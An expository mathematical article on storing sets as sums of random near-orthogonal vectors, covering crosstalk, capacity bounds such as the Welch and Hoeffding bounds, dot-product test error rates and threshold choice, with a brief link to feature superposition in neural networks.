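# Storing sets as sums of near-orthogonal vectors: error rates, capacity, and the link to features in neural networks

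## How a sum of vectors can store a set

Adding vectors is among the simplest ways to store a set. Each possible item, such as a word in a dictionary, has its own fixed vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand random numbers. Storing a set means adding its members' vectors entry by entry and keeping only the total. A short calculation that compares a word's vector with the total usually determines correctly whether the word is in the set. The total has the same number of entries as a single word's vector, however many words are in the set. Psychologists proposed this method in the early 1970s as a model of human recognition memory, engineers later built a style of computing on it, and some AI researchers think neural networks represent the properties of their inputs in a similar way.

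### Vectors and dot products

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension, d, is the number of entries in the list. One can draw a vector with two or three entries as an arrow, and the same arithmetic applies to longer vectors that one can't draw. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Vectors add entry by entry, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2).

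The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (3, 4) · (1, −2) = 3 − 8 = −5. The dot product also equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length 1, it is therefore the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal. For example, (4, −3) is orthogonal to (3, 4) because their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0.

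A set can be stored as the sum of its items' vectors. Suppose every item has a vector of length 1 and these vectors are all orthogonal to one another. Each vector then has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other vector. The dot product distributes over addition, meaning x · (y + z) = x · y + x · z, so the dot product of an item's vector with the sum is exactly 1 if the item is in the set and 0 if it is not.

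A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal vectors, so the exact version can handle at most d possible items, no better than a checklist with one box per item. Random vectors can get around this limit because in high dimensions two random directions are very likely to be near-orthogonal, with a dot product close to zero. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) notes that the angle between two random real vectors of 10,000 dimensions is almost certainly within 5 degrees of a right angle. Far more than d vectors can be near-orthogonal to one another, but every comparison then has a small error.

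### The scheme

Let m be the number of possible items and k the number in the set.

1. Draw a codebook. Each of the m possible items gets a random item vector with d entries and length 1. A common recipe is to toss a fair coin for every entry, write down +1 or −1, and divide the whole vector by √d. After that the codebook never changes.
2. Add up the item vectors of the k items in the set. The result is the sum vector.
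3. To test an item, take the dot product of its item vector with the sum vector, and declare the item present if the result exceeds a threshold such as ½.

Because the dot product distributes over addition, an item's test score is the sum of its dot products with the k stored items. A stored item scores 1 from the match with its own copy, plus its dot products with the other k − 1 items, while an absent item scores only its dot products with all k. The 1 is the signal, and the other dot products are crosstalk. With random signs, each crosstalk term averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.35 in 8 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Terms of opposite sign partly cancel, but the total crosstalk still grows with k, and its size relative to the signal determines how often the test fails.

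Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, write the same scheme as a matrix multiplication. The item vectors are the columns of a matrix with d rows and m columns, and the set is a list of m zeros and ones, with a one for each member. Multiplying the matrix by the list gives the sum vector. Storing a set therefore compresses m numbers into d numbers, and capacity is how far a list of mostly zeros can be compressed and still be recovered.

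### An example in eight dimensions

For example, a shopping list might contain apples and bread but not cheese. Eight coin tosses per item might give the signs in the table below. The table leaves out the division by √8 to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers, so a vector's dot product with itself is 8 instead of 1. Dividing any dot product by 8 restores the usual scale.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
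|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bread | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cheese | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Apples + bread | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

To test for apples, multiply the first row by the last entry by entry and add the products, which gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 10, or 1.25 after division by 8. The match of apples with itself contributes 8 of the 10. The other 2 is crosstalk from bread, whose signs agree with those of apples in five places and disagree in three. The same test for cheese gives −2 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 2, or 0.25. This is all crosstalk, the sum of cheese's dot products with apples (4) and bread (−2). A threshold of ½ correctly classifies apples as in the set and cheese as not in it.

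Eight dimensions are far too few for serious use, as the example shows. The sum has nonzero entries in only five positions, so any sign vector that matches its signs in those five scores 10. Eight of the 256 possible sign vectors do, including those for apples and bread. If the coin tosses had given cheese one of the other six, it would also have scored 10, and no threshold could have separated it from the real members. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, give more than 1,000 dimensions as a rule of thumb.

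### What addition preserves and what it discards

The set can change after it is stored. Adding milk to the list takes one vector addition, whatever the list already holds. Removing an item takes one subtraction. For example, subtracting the apples vector from the sum in the table leaves exactly the bread vector. This exactness depends on using the plain sum. Many implementations round each entry back to +1 or −1 after adding, but Kleyko and colleagues note that the unrounded sum allows removal without disturbing the other items.

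However, the arithmetic does not prevent mistakes. If we subtract cheese, which was never on the list, its score drops from 0.25 to −0.75, as if the list held minus one cheese. If we add apples a second time, the sum holds two copies and apples scores 2.25. The scheme therefore stores a collection with counts, and an item's score estimates its count. The second copy of apples also doubles the crosstalk in bread's score, raising it from 1.25 to 1.5 even though bread is still there only once.

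Adding the sum vectors of two sets gives the sum vector of the combined collection, in which an item from both sets appears twice. Accepting every score clearly above the crosstalk gives the approximate union, and accepting only scores near 2 gives the approximate intersection. Taking the dot product of the two sum vectors gives an estimate of how many members the sets share, without testing any item. Clarkson and colleagues work out the dimension needed for this estimate. If a second shopper's list has apples and cheese, the dot product of its sum vector with the first list's is 12, or 1.5 on the usual scale, while the true overlap is 1.

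A sum does not record the order of its items, since apples plus bread is the same vector as bread plus apples. It also does not record how they are grouped. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, gives the example of a red circle and a blue triangle. If "red", "circle", "blue" and "triangle" each have a vector and the memory is their sum, a red triangle and a blue circle produce the same memory. The usual remedies make new vectors before adding. One can shuffle the entries of an item vector by a fixed rule, once for each place in a sequence, or combine the vectors for "red" and "circle" by a kind of multiplication, called binding, into a vector that resembles neither. The memory is still a sum of these new vectors, so the limits of addition still apply, which is why Plate discusses plain sums in a paper about richer structures.

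The sum is also useless without the codebook. Plate distinguishes recognition, deciding whether a given item is in the memory, from recall, producing the item from the memory itself. Addition allows only recognition. He compares it to a multiple-exposure photograph, in which a familiar object is easy to recognise. The simplest way to list the contents of a sum is to run the test on each of the m codebook entries.

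One vector of d numbers can hold several vectors of the same length, but only with very poor fidelity. This is sufficient because the memory only needs enough information to distinguish the stored items from the other entries in the codebook, and the codebook supplies the exact vectors. In Plate's example, three pairs of items drawn from 1,024 possible items amount to slightly less than 60 bits, and a vector of 512 elements stores them comfortably.

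By convention, the codebook does not count towards the size of the memory, although for 100,000 words and 1,000 dimensions it contains 100 million signs, while the sum contains only 1,000 small whole numbers. The convention is reasonable when many sums share one codebook. A program can also regenerate the vectors on demand instead of storing them, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) mentions. If the codebook would serve only one set, such as a shopping list, it is better to store the words themselves.

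### Origins and names

The scheme began as a theory of how people recognise words from a list. In the psychologist James Anderson's "matched-filter" model, each studied word is a random vector, the memory is the sum of these vectors, and the answer to "was this word on the list?" depends on the dot product of the word's vector with the memory. Caplan and colleagues (2022) trace the model to a 1970 paper, while Murdock and Lamon (1988), in *The replacement effect*, cite one from 1973. Murdock and Lamon also describe a serious defect in the model as an account of human memory. It predicts that studying the list again will not improve recognition, because adding a second copy of every word strengthens the signal but spreads the scores out in the same proportion. In their first experiment, however, subjects who saw the same 80 words three times recognised about 76% of them after the first round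 and about 97% after the third, and their false alarms fell from 10% to 3%. The same arithmetic applies to a machine's memory, so storing every item twice does not make recognition more accurate.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers including Paul Smolensky, Ernst Kussul, Pentti Kanerva and Tony Plate looked for ways to represent structured information, such as sentences, in vectors of this kind. They were responding in part to critics who held that neural networks could not represent such structure. Plate published his holographic reduced representations in 1991 and gave a fuller account in the 1995 paper. His method binds two vectors into a third of the same dimension and stores many such pairs by adding them. Kanerva developed a version with binary vectors in the mid-1990s. The name "vector symbolic architecture" comes from Gayler (2004), *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer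 Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, which is usually cited as 2003, the year he presented it. Kanerva introduced the term "hyperdimensional computing" in 2009, and the two names now refer to the same family of methods. Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven of these methods. All of them combine vectors by some form of addition, but they differ in the kind of numbers they use and, most of all, in how they bind.

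Papers differ more in their terms than in their methods. An item vector is often called a "hypervector", and near-orthogonal vectors are called "quasi-orthogonal" or "pseudo-orthogonal". The codebook is also called "item memory", "clean-up memory" or "dictionary". The survey by Kleyko and colleagues lists "bundling", "addition" and "superposition" as names for adding the vectors.

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, also use the term "superposition" for an arrangement of features that resembles a sum of item vectors. Features are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French". The researchers hypothesize that a network gives each feature its own direction and represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Unlike item vectors, which are chosen by coin tosses, these directions are learned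 in training, and no one supplies a codebook. Whether the two arrangements are the same is an empirical question.

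## How many near-orthogonal directions fit in a space

Every possible item needs its own item vector, so the number of near-orthogonal vectors that fit in d dimensions limits the codebook size m. This limit grows exponentially with d, so a few thousand dimensions have room for more items than anyone could list. This does not mean that one sum can hold that many items.

The usual measure of near-orthogonality is a codebook's incoherence, μ, which is the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between two different item vectors. A small μ means that even the worst pair is close to a right angle. Some authors call the same number "coherence". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call a codebook μ-incoherent if every overlap is below μ.

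### One random pair

The typical size of the dot product between two random sign vectors, 1/√d, follows from adding variances. Each pair of corresponding entries contributes +1/d if the signs agree and −1/d if they disagree, so each contribution has variance 1/d². The d contributions are independent, so the variance of their sum is d × 1/d² = 1/d. The typical size is the square root of that, about 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions.

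However, a codebook contains many pairs of vectors, and its incoherence depends on the pair with the largest overlap. In 1,000 dimensions, a dot product of 0.1 requires the signs to agree in 550 places, and a dot product of 0.2 requires 600. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, implies that two random sign vectors in d dimensions overlap by μ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2).

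To prove the bound, let S be the sum of d random signs, so that the dot product is S/d, and let t be any positive number. S reaches μd exactly when exp(tS) reaches exp(tμd). A nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so we need to bound the mean of exp(tS). Since the signs are independent, this mean is a product of d equal factors, (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2. Comparing power series term by term shows that each factor is at most exp(t²/2), so the probability is at most exp(dt²/2 − tμd). This is smallest at t = μ, where it equals exp(−dμ²/2). Dot products of −μ or below are equally likely, which gives the factor of 2.

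For d = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, the bound is 0.013, while the true probability is about 0.0017. For μ = 0.2, the bound is about 4 in a billion.

### A whole codebook

A codebook of m vectors has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on one another. This is the union bound. Applied to all the pairs, it gives a probability below m²·exp(−dμ²/2) that any overlap reaches μ. As long as this number is no more than 1, at least one outcome of the coin tosses must produce a codebook with every overlap below μ. The argument therefore guarantees room for about exp(dμ²/4) vectors:

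| Dimension | Overlaps below 0.1 | Overlaps below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 148 | 485 million |
| 4,000 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The number of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, so doubling the dimension squares the number. Doubling the permitted overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the dimension. These figures guarantee only that a suitable codebook exists. Dividing them by ten gives codebook sizes for which a single random draw has a 99% chance of success.

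The table shows only 12 because the argument is weak at that size. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 1,000 vectors with no overlap. "Exponentially many" describes growth with d at a fixed μ, and for a small μ the argument guarantees more than d vectors only when d is large.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Many writers, including Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, derive the exponential count from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. This is a 1984 result which guarantees that any n points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped into about (log n)/ε² dimensions with every squared distance preserved to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Applying the lemma to the origin and m orthogonal vectors of length 1 in m dimensions gives m near-orthogonal vectors. Their lengths stay near 1 because the lemma nearly preserves their distances from the origin. It also nearly preserves the distances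 between them, so their dot products stay near 0, since x · y is half of |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|². After the vectors are rescaled to length 1, no overlap exceeds 2ε/(1 − ε).

The standard proofs of the lemma use the same method as the direct count. They pick the map at random, bound the error for one pair and take a union bound over all pairs. But the lemma preserves the distances among arbitrary points, and this generality weakens its guarantee. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions*, applied it to 768 dimensions with a permitted overlap of about ⅓ and could guarantee only 13 directions. The direct bound, exp(dμ²/4), gives 1.8 billion for the same case. The lemma's exponent is eight times smaller because it needs an ε of about half the permitted overlap and because the version Luisto used has a worse constant. At an overlap of 0.1,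 both methods guarantee fewer directions than the space's 768 axes.

### Limits on any arrangement

When m > d, the largest overlap among m unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is known as the Welch bound. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the m × m table of dot products. The table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues because the vectors have only d dimensions. These eigenvalues add up to m, the sum of the ones on the diagonal, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m²/d − m for the squared overlaps. Dividing by the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that bound.

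For m much larger than d, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d. When the maximum overlap μ is below that level, the number of directions is no longer exponential. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives the limit m ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²) for μ < 1/√d. In 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,111 directions can have overlaps no larger than 0.01.

The best-known general limit for dot products above 1/√d comes from Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* (2009). Alon proves that if an m-by-m matrix has ones on the diagonal and no other entry larger than μ in absolute value, with μ between 1/√m and ½, then its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at least a constant times log m / (μ² log(1/μ)). The table of dot products is such a matrix and has rank at most d, so m can be at most exponential in dμ² log(1/μ). Choosing vectors at random achieves an exponent proportional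 to dμ².

Alon's proof raises every entry of the table to the same power p. The ones don't change, and the overlaps shrink to at most μᵖ. For a large enough p, the overlaps are so small that, by the eigenvalue argument above, the new table has rank at least m/2. Its rank is also at most (d + p − 1)!/(p!(d − 1)!), because each of its rows is a combination of products of p rows from a basis of the old table, and there are only that many such products. Comparing the two bounds gives the theorem.

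A factor of log(1/μ) separates what random choice achieves from what Alon's theorem rules out. Alon listed removing this factor, for sufficiently large m, as the main open problem. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that some sets of points need the lemma's full dimension, without losing this factor. Their proof does not settle the number of near-orthogonal vectors, because a bound for some sets of points need not hold for orthogonal ones. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026) recounts that Larsen and Nelson's earlier result for linear maps already relied on a family of examples different from Alon's. *Explicit Almost-Optimal ε-Balanced Codes via Free Expander Walks* (2026) reports that the gap remains for sign vectors.

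### What careful arrangement gains

Choosing the vectors one at a time, each nearly orthogonal to those already chosen, guarantees a larger set than drawing them all at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, each chosen vector rules out at most a fraction 2·exp(−dμ²/2) of all possible sign vectors, so at least ½·exp(dμ²/2) vectors can be chosen. In 1,000 dimensions with overlaps below 0.2, this raises the guarantee from 22,000 vectors to 243 million. This is the Gilbert–Varshamov argument from coding theory. The exponent is twice that of the union bound, and Alon's theorem limits any further increase in it to a factor of order log(1/μ).

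Another approach is to fix the number of vectors and try to push them apart. Luisto did this on a computer, mostly by treating the vectors and their opposites as points that repel one another and moving them step by step. The table compares his best results in 1,024 dimensions with the Welch bound and with the largest overlap expected among random vectors, estimated from the normal distribution.

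| Number of vectors | Random choice | Luisto's best | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| 8,000 | 0.17 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Arranging the vectors cuts the worst overlap by a factor of about four for 2,000 vectors and about two and a half for 8,000. No one knows how close these results are to the best possible. Luisto's upper limit, calculated from the surface area of a sphere, allows more than 10¹³⁴ directions with overlaps below 0.1 in 768 dimensions, far more than any computer search has produced.

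Arranging the vectors carefully instead of choosing them at random removes the worst overlaps but barely changes the typical one. This helps a sum much less than one would expect from the table, because crosstalk adds up the overlaps of many pairs and so depends mostly on their typical size. The derivation of the Welch bound also gives a lower limit on the root-mean-square overlap, the square root of the average squared overlap. For 8,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, this limit is 0.029, and random vectors already have 0.031.

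### From pairs to sums

The exponential count invites an argument about storage:

1. For a fixed μ, the number of directions with overlaps below μ grows exponentially with d.
2. Every possible item can therefore have its own direction, even if there are exponentially many items.
3. An item stored alone is easy to read, since it scores 1 and every other item scores less than μ.
4. Items that are easy to read alone are also easy to read together.
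5. One sum can therefore hold exponentially many items at once.

The first three steps are correct. Step 4 is false, because μ limits the overlap of a single pair, while a score in a sum adds up the overlaps with all the stored items. With μ = 0.2, three stored items can give an absent item a score of almost 0.6, above the threshold of ½. In a random codebook the overlaps partly cancel, but the number of items a sum can hold still grows at best roughly in proportion to d.

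Garg and colleagues write that a neural network layer can "store" exponentially many features. They mean the m features that the layer can represent, of which only k are active on any one input. The word "store" makes it easier to assume, wrongly, that all m can be active at once.

A counting argument also rules out the conclusion for sign vectors. The 22,000 vectors from the example in 1,000 dimensions have 2²²⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Apart from the common scale factor, each entry of a sum is a whole number with at most 22,001 possible values, so there are at most 22,001¹⁰⁰⁰ different sums, or about 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰. Many different sets must therefore share the same sum.

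Three vectors in a plane are enough to show the failure. Shi and colleagues give the example of unit vectors at 120° to one another, such as (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each pair has a dot product of −½, and the Welch bound for three vectors in two dimensions is ½, so no other arrangement has lower incoherence. A single item is easy to read because it scores 1 and the other two score −½. Two items together are also readable because each scores ½ and the absent one scores −1. But all three vectors add up to (0, 0), the same sum as the empty set, so no decoder can tell those two sets apart.

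The problem also occurs with overlaps much smaller than ½. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,001 vectors can be arranged symmetrically so that every pair has a dot product of −0.001, and these also add up to zero. Low incoherence does prevent small sets from adding up to zero. If k item vectors add up to zero, then the dot products of any one of them with all k also add up to zero. Its dot product with itself is 1, so its dot products with the other k − 1 must add up to −1. Each of those is at least −μ, so k must be at least 1 + 1/μ. With μ = 0.2, a set needs at least six items to have the same sum as the empty set.

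Recovering the items in a sum therefore requires a condition on combinations of vectors as well as on pairs. Levine separates the number of directions that fit from the recovery of sums, and for recovery uses a condition called restricted isometry. It requires every weighted sum of up to a given number of item vectors to have nearly the length it would have if the vectors were exactly orthogonal. Three orthogonal vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √3, whereas the three vectors in the plane have a sum of length 0.

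## The dot-product test and its error rates

When the item vectors are random, the crosstalk in a score follows a known distribution, which determines how often the dot-product test fails. The example throughout is a codebook of m = 10,000 random sign vectors in d = 1,000 dimensions, roughly one for each word in a small dictionary.

### Signal and crosstalk

Let a be the item vector being tested and b₁, …, bₖ the item vectors of the stored items. The score is a · b₁ + … + a · bₖ.

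If the item is absent, each of the k terms is the dot product of two different random vectors, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The terms are independent because, once a is fixed, each depends on a different stored vector. Their variances therefore add, so the score has mean 0 and variance k/d.

If the item is in the set, its vector's dot product with itself contributes exactly 1 to the score and the other k − 1 terms are crosstalk, so the score has mean 1 and variance (k − 1)/d.

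With 50 stored items, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of √(50/1,000) = 0.224 for an absent item and 0.221 for a stored one. The mean dot products for stored and absent items are always 1 apart, so the test works well as long as the standard deviation is much smaller than 1.

Iscen, Furon and colleagues (2014) show in *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* that the same variances hold for vectors of length 1 that point in uniformly random directions. The squared entries of such a vector add up to 1 and no axis is favoured, so its squared dot product with any fixed direction averages 1/d. The vectors in Plate's holographic reduced representations vary in length because their entries are normally distributed, so a vector's dot product with itself is 1 only on average. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) calculate in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory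 in recurrent neural networks* that a stored item's score then has variance (k + 1)/d, so the score is noisy even when the set has only one item.

### False positives and false negatives

For sign vectors, the score of an absent item is the sum of kd independent random signs, divided by d. Because kd is large, the score closely follows a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. Let Q(x) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds x. For example, Q(1) is 0.16, Q(2) is 0.023 and Q(5) is about 3 in 10 million.

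An absent item causes a false positive when its crosstalk exceeds the threshold t. This crosstalk has standard deviation √(k/d), so the false-positive rate is Q(t√(d/k)). A stored item causes a false negative when crosstalk lowers its score from 1 to below t, at a rate of Q((1 − t)√(d/(k − 1))). With the threshold at ½, halfway between the two means, the rates are Q(½√(d/k)) and Q(½√(d/(k − 1))).

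To find the expected number of errors over the whole codebook, multiply the false-positive rate by the m − k absent items and the false-negative rate by the k stored ones:

| Stored items | False-positive rate | Expected false positives | False-negative rate | Expected false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000029 | 0.003 | 0.00000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 20 | 0.00020 | 2.0 | 0.00014 | 0.003 |
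| 50 | 0.0127 | 126 | 0.0120 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.0569 | 564 | 0.0560 | 5.6 |

The two error rates are close for the larger sets, but the expected error counts differ by a factor of hundreds because almost every item in the codebook is absent from the set. The expected number of false positives also rises abruptly, by a factor of about 700 when the set grows from 10 items to 20.

These probabilities refer to the random draw of the codebook. Once the codebook and the set are fixed, the test is deterministic. An absent item that passes once will pass every time, so repeating the test can't correct an error.

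The number of false positives also varies from set to set, partly because some sum vectors are longer than others. Iscen and colleagues show that for a given sum vector, the variance of an absent item's score is the squared length of the sum divided by d. The squared length averages k, but with 20 items in 1,000 dimensions it has a standard deviation of about 4% of k. A sum whose squared length is one standard deviation below average gives about 1.5 expected false positives, and one whose squared length is one standard deviation above gives about 2.7. Around 15% of sets of 20 produce no false positives.

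### Where the normal approximation misleads

With few dimensions and few items, the possible scores are too widely spaced for a smooth curve to approximate their distribution well. In the eight-dimensional shopping list, with two items stored, every score is a multiple of 0.25. The formula gives cheese a 15.9% chance of a false positive, while counting the outcomes of the 16 signs gives 10.5%. Another 12.2% of outcomes land exactly on the threshold of ½, so counting ties as present raises the false-positive rate to 22.7%.

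The approximation also fails far out in the tail, because a normal variable can take any value but an absent item's score can't exceed k. If only one item is stored in 1,000 dimensions, the normal formula overstates the false-positive rate by a factor of several hundred, but this is harmless because both rates are below 10⁻⁵⁵. For uniformly random directions, Iscen and colleagues derive the exact distribution of an absent item's score for a given sum vector, and find that it is close to normal only for scores much smaller than the length of the sum. That length is about √k, so a threshold of ½ becomes smaller relative to it as the set grows, and the approximation improves. For sign vectors with k = 10, the exact false-positive rate is 2.7 in 10 million, and the normal formula gives 2.9 in 10 million.

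Hoeffding's inequality, applied to kd signs, proves that the false-positive rate at threshold ½ is at most exp(−d/(8k)). *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) uses the union bound to extend such a bound to all absent items at once. The proven bound is looser than the normal approximation. For 10 stored items, it gives at most 0.037 expected false positives, compared with 0.003 from the approximation. For 50, it gives at most 817, compared with 126.

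Simulations support the normal formula. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) reports 40,000 trials for each combination of 2 to 24 stored items, 512 to 4,096 possible items and 64 to 512 dimensions. A trial failed if any item's crosstalk exceeded a chosen tolerance. As failures became rare, their measured frequency converged on the normal estimate. Vompa compared the two only where at least 100 trials had failed, a failure rate of at least 0.25%. With 4,096 possible items, that minimum corresponds to about 6 errors in 10 million scores, so the comparison can reach quite far into the tail.

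This analysis assumes independent random vectors. Iscen and colleagues' formulas did not predict the error rates they measured on vectors computed from photographs. Those vectors had 1,920 entries but seemed to vary in far fewer directions, which is a problem of correlation between items.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold removes false positives and adds false negatives. With 50 stored items, moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the expected false positives from 126 to 36 and raises the expected false negatives from 0.6 to 1.8.

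The total number of errors is lowest where a small further increase would add as many misses as it removes false positives. This is the score at which absent and stored items are equally common. If both kinds of score have variance k/d, the condition is

(m − k) · exp(−dt²/(2k)) = k · exp(−d(1 − t)²/(2k)).

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = ½ + (k/d) · ln((m − k)/k).

The threshold belongs at ½ only if half of the possible items are stored. It moves up as absent items become more numerous, but only with the logarithm of their ratio to the stored ones. In the example, the best thresholds are:

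| Stored items | Best threshold | Expected false positives | Expected false negatives | Total | Total at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 10 | 127 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 12 | 45 | 57 | 569 |

When 50 items are stored, a threshold of ½ produces more than 50 errors, which is worse than declaring every item absent. The best threshold reduces the total to 10 errors, 7 of which are stored items that the test misses. Beyond about 110 stored items, the best threshold is above 1, which limits false positives but causes the test to miss most of the set.

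Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, prove that this formula is optimal for the more general problem of picking out the few nonzero entries of a long list from noisy measurements. Under normal noise of equal variance, no rule that judges each entry by its own measurement alone has a lower worst-case expected number of errors. The result allows the noise in different entries to be correlated, which matters here because any two stored items share a crosstalk term, their dot product with each other. Vompa notes that with only two stored items, one large overlap therefore makes both fail. The proof leaves open whether a decoder that considers all the scores jointly could do better.

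The formula requires k, which someone reading the memory may not know. The squared length of the sum vector estimates k. Thomas and colleagues bound the error of this estimate by the codebook's incoherence. For random vectors, its standard deviation is √(2k(k − 1)/d), so 50 stored items give an estimate of 50 ± 2.2, which is accurate enough to set the threshold within about 0.01 of its best value.

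Minimising the total number of errors makes sense only if both kinds are equally harmful. They were not for Iscen and colleagues, who used sum vectors to speed up image search. They divided a collection into groups, stored one sum per group, and compared each query with the sums first. They then checked individual images only in the groups that passed the test. The search could not recover an image after a false negative, whereas a false positive only added a few dot products. They therefore chose an acceptable miss rate and set the threshold to match. In the running example with 50 stored items, a miss rate of 1% gives a threshold of 0.485 and about 150 false positives. With random groups of ten from about a million images, their search nearly matched the quality of checking every image and used roughly a third of the vector operations.

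Another way to avoid misses is to cancel the crosstalk when storing the set, when all its members are known. Iscen and colleagues store a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that every stored item scores exactly 1. The variance for absent items rises only from k/d to k/(d − k). With 50 items and a threshold just below 1, the test then misses nothing and produces fewer than 0.1 false positives. However, the weights depend on the whole set, so adding an item changes all of them.

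### Four different tasks

Papers report accuracy for several tasks that place very different demands on the same sum vector. In the example with 50 stored items, the results differ widely between tasks.

When the test checks a single named item, a threshold of ½ gives the right answer for about 98.7% of absent items and 98.8% of stored ones. The best threshold for a single question depends on how likely the item is to be absent, so the odds of absence replace (m − k)/k in the formula. If half of the questions are about stored items, the best threshold is ½.

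Andrecut (2018) measures the test this way in *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics*, with equal numbers of members and non-members. He finds that precision, the share of items declared present that really are, is at least 90% as long as the standard deviation √(k/d) is at most 0.375. He concludes that 1,000 dimensions can handle 375 items, but this treats 0.375 as the value of k/d. His formula gives a limit of about 140 items, and with 375 the test would be wrong about 21% of the time.

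Listing the whole set by running the same test on all 10,000 codebook entries returns about 49 of the 50 stored items and 126 false positives, so only 28% of the list is correct. The same sum vector, threshold and error rates work well for testing a single item. At Andrecut's corrected limit of 140 items, the list would contain about 127 real members and 895 false ones. To produce a correct list, each test must be far more reliable than it needs to be for a question about one item.

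A reader who knows k can return the k highest-scoring items instead of using a fixed threshold. Schlegel and colleagues measure capacity this way. For 20 stored items, the top 20 are all correct at least 95% of the time, whereas a threshold of ½ avoids false positives only about 15% of the time. For 50 stored items, the top 50 include five or six wrong ones. Results measured this way therefore look much better than results for a threshold of ½, even with identical vectors.

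If exactly one of two candidates is stored, the reader can pick the one with the higher score without using a threshold. The difference between the scores has mean 1 and variance of about 2k/d, so the choice is wrong with probability Q(√(d/(2k))). For 50 items this is 0.08%, about a sixteenth of the threshold test's error rate. The error rate is lower because the margin doubles from ½ to 1, while the noise grows only by a factor of √2.

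Frady and colleagues study this task with sequences in which every position holds one of 27 symbols, the letters and the space. To recall the symbol at a position, their decoder picks the one with the highest of the 27 scores. At k = 50 and d = 1,000, this choice is correct about 98.6% of the time. They found that the formula matched simulations for several kinds of random vectors, and that when k is large, accuracy depends only on d/k and the number of candidates. If a position may be empty, the decoder needs a threshold again, because it would otherwise pick a symbol even when none is present.

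Best-match accuracy also needs to be compared with random guessing, which is right half the time with two candidates but less than 4% of the time with 27.

The dot product of two sum vectors estimates the overlap of their sets. The error comes from crosstalk between every pair of different items, one from each set. For sets of sizes k₁ and k₂ with few items in common, the crosstalk has a variance of about k₁k₂/d. Clarkson and colleagues point out that testing one item is the special case where one set has a single member.

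Two sets of 50 that share 10 items give an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.6. That easily distinguishes 10 shared items from none, but rounding to the nearest whole number gives exactly 10 only about a quarter of the time. Thomas and colleagues prove that the error is at most k₁k₂ times the incoherence. A random codebook of this size has an incoherence of about 0.18, so the limit is around 450, more than the size of either set. The typical error is far smaller because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel.

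Overlap between two sets can still be estimated when tests of single items are unreliable. With 500 items in each set, a test of one item at threshold ½ is wrong about 24% of the time. But if the sets share 100 items, their dot product estimates the overlap as 100 ± 16, which is enough to show that the sets are related but not which items they share.

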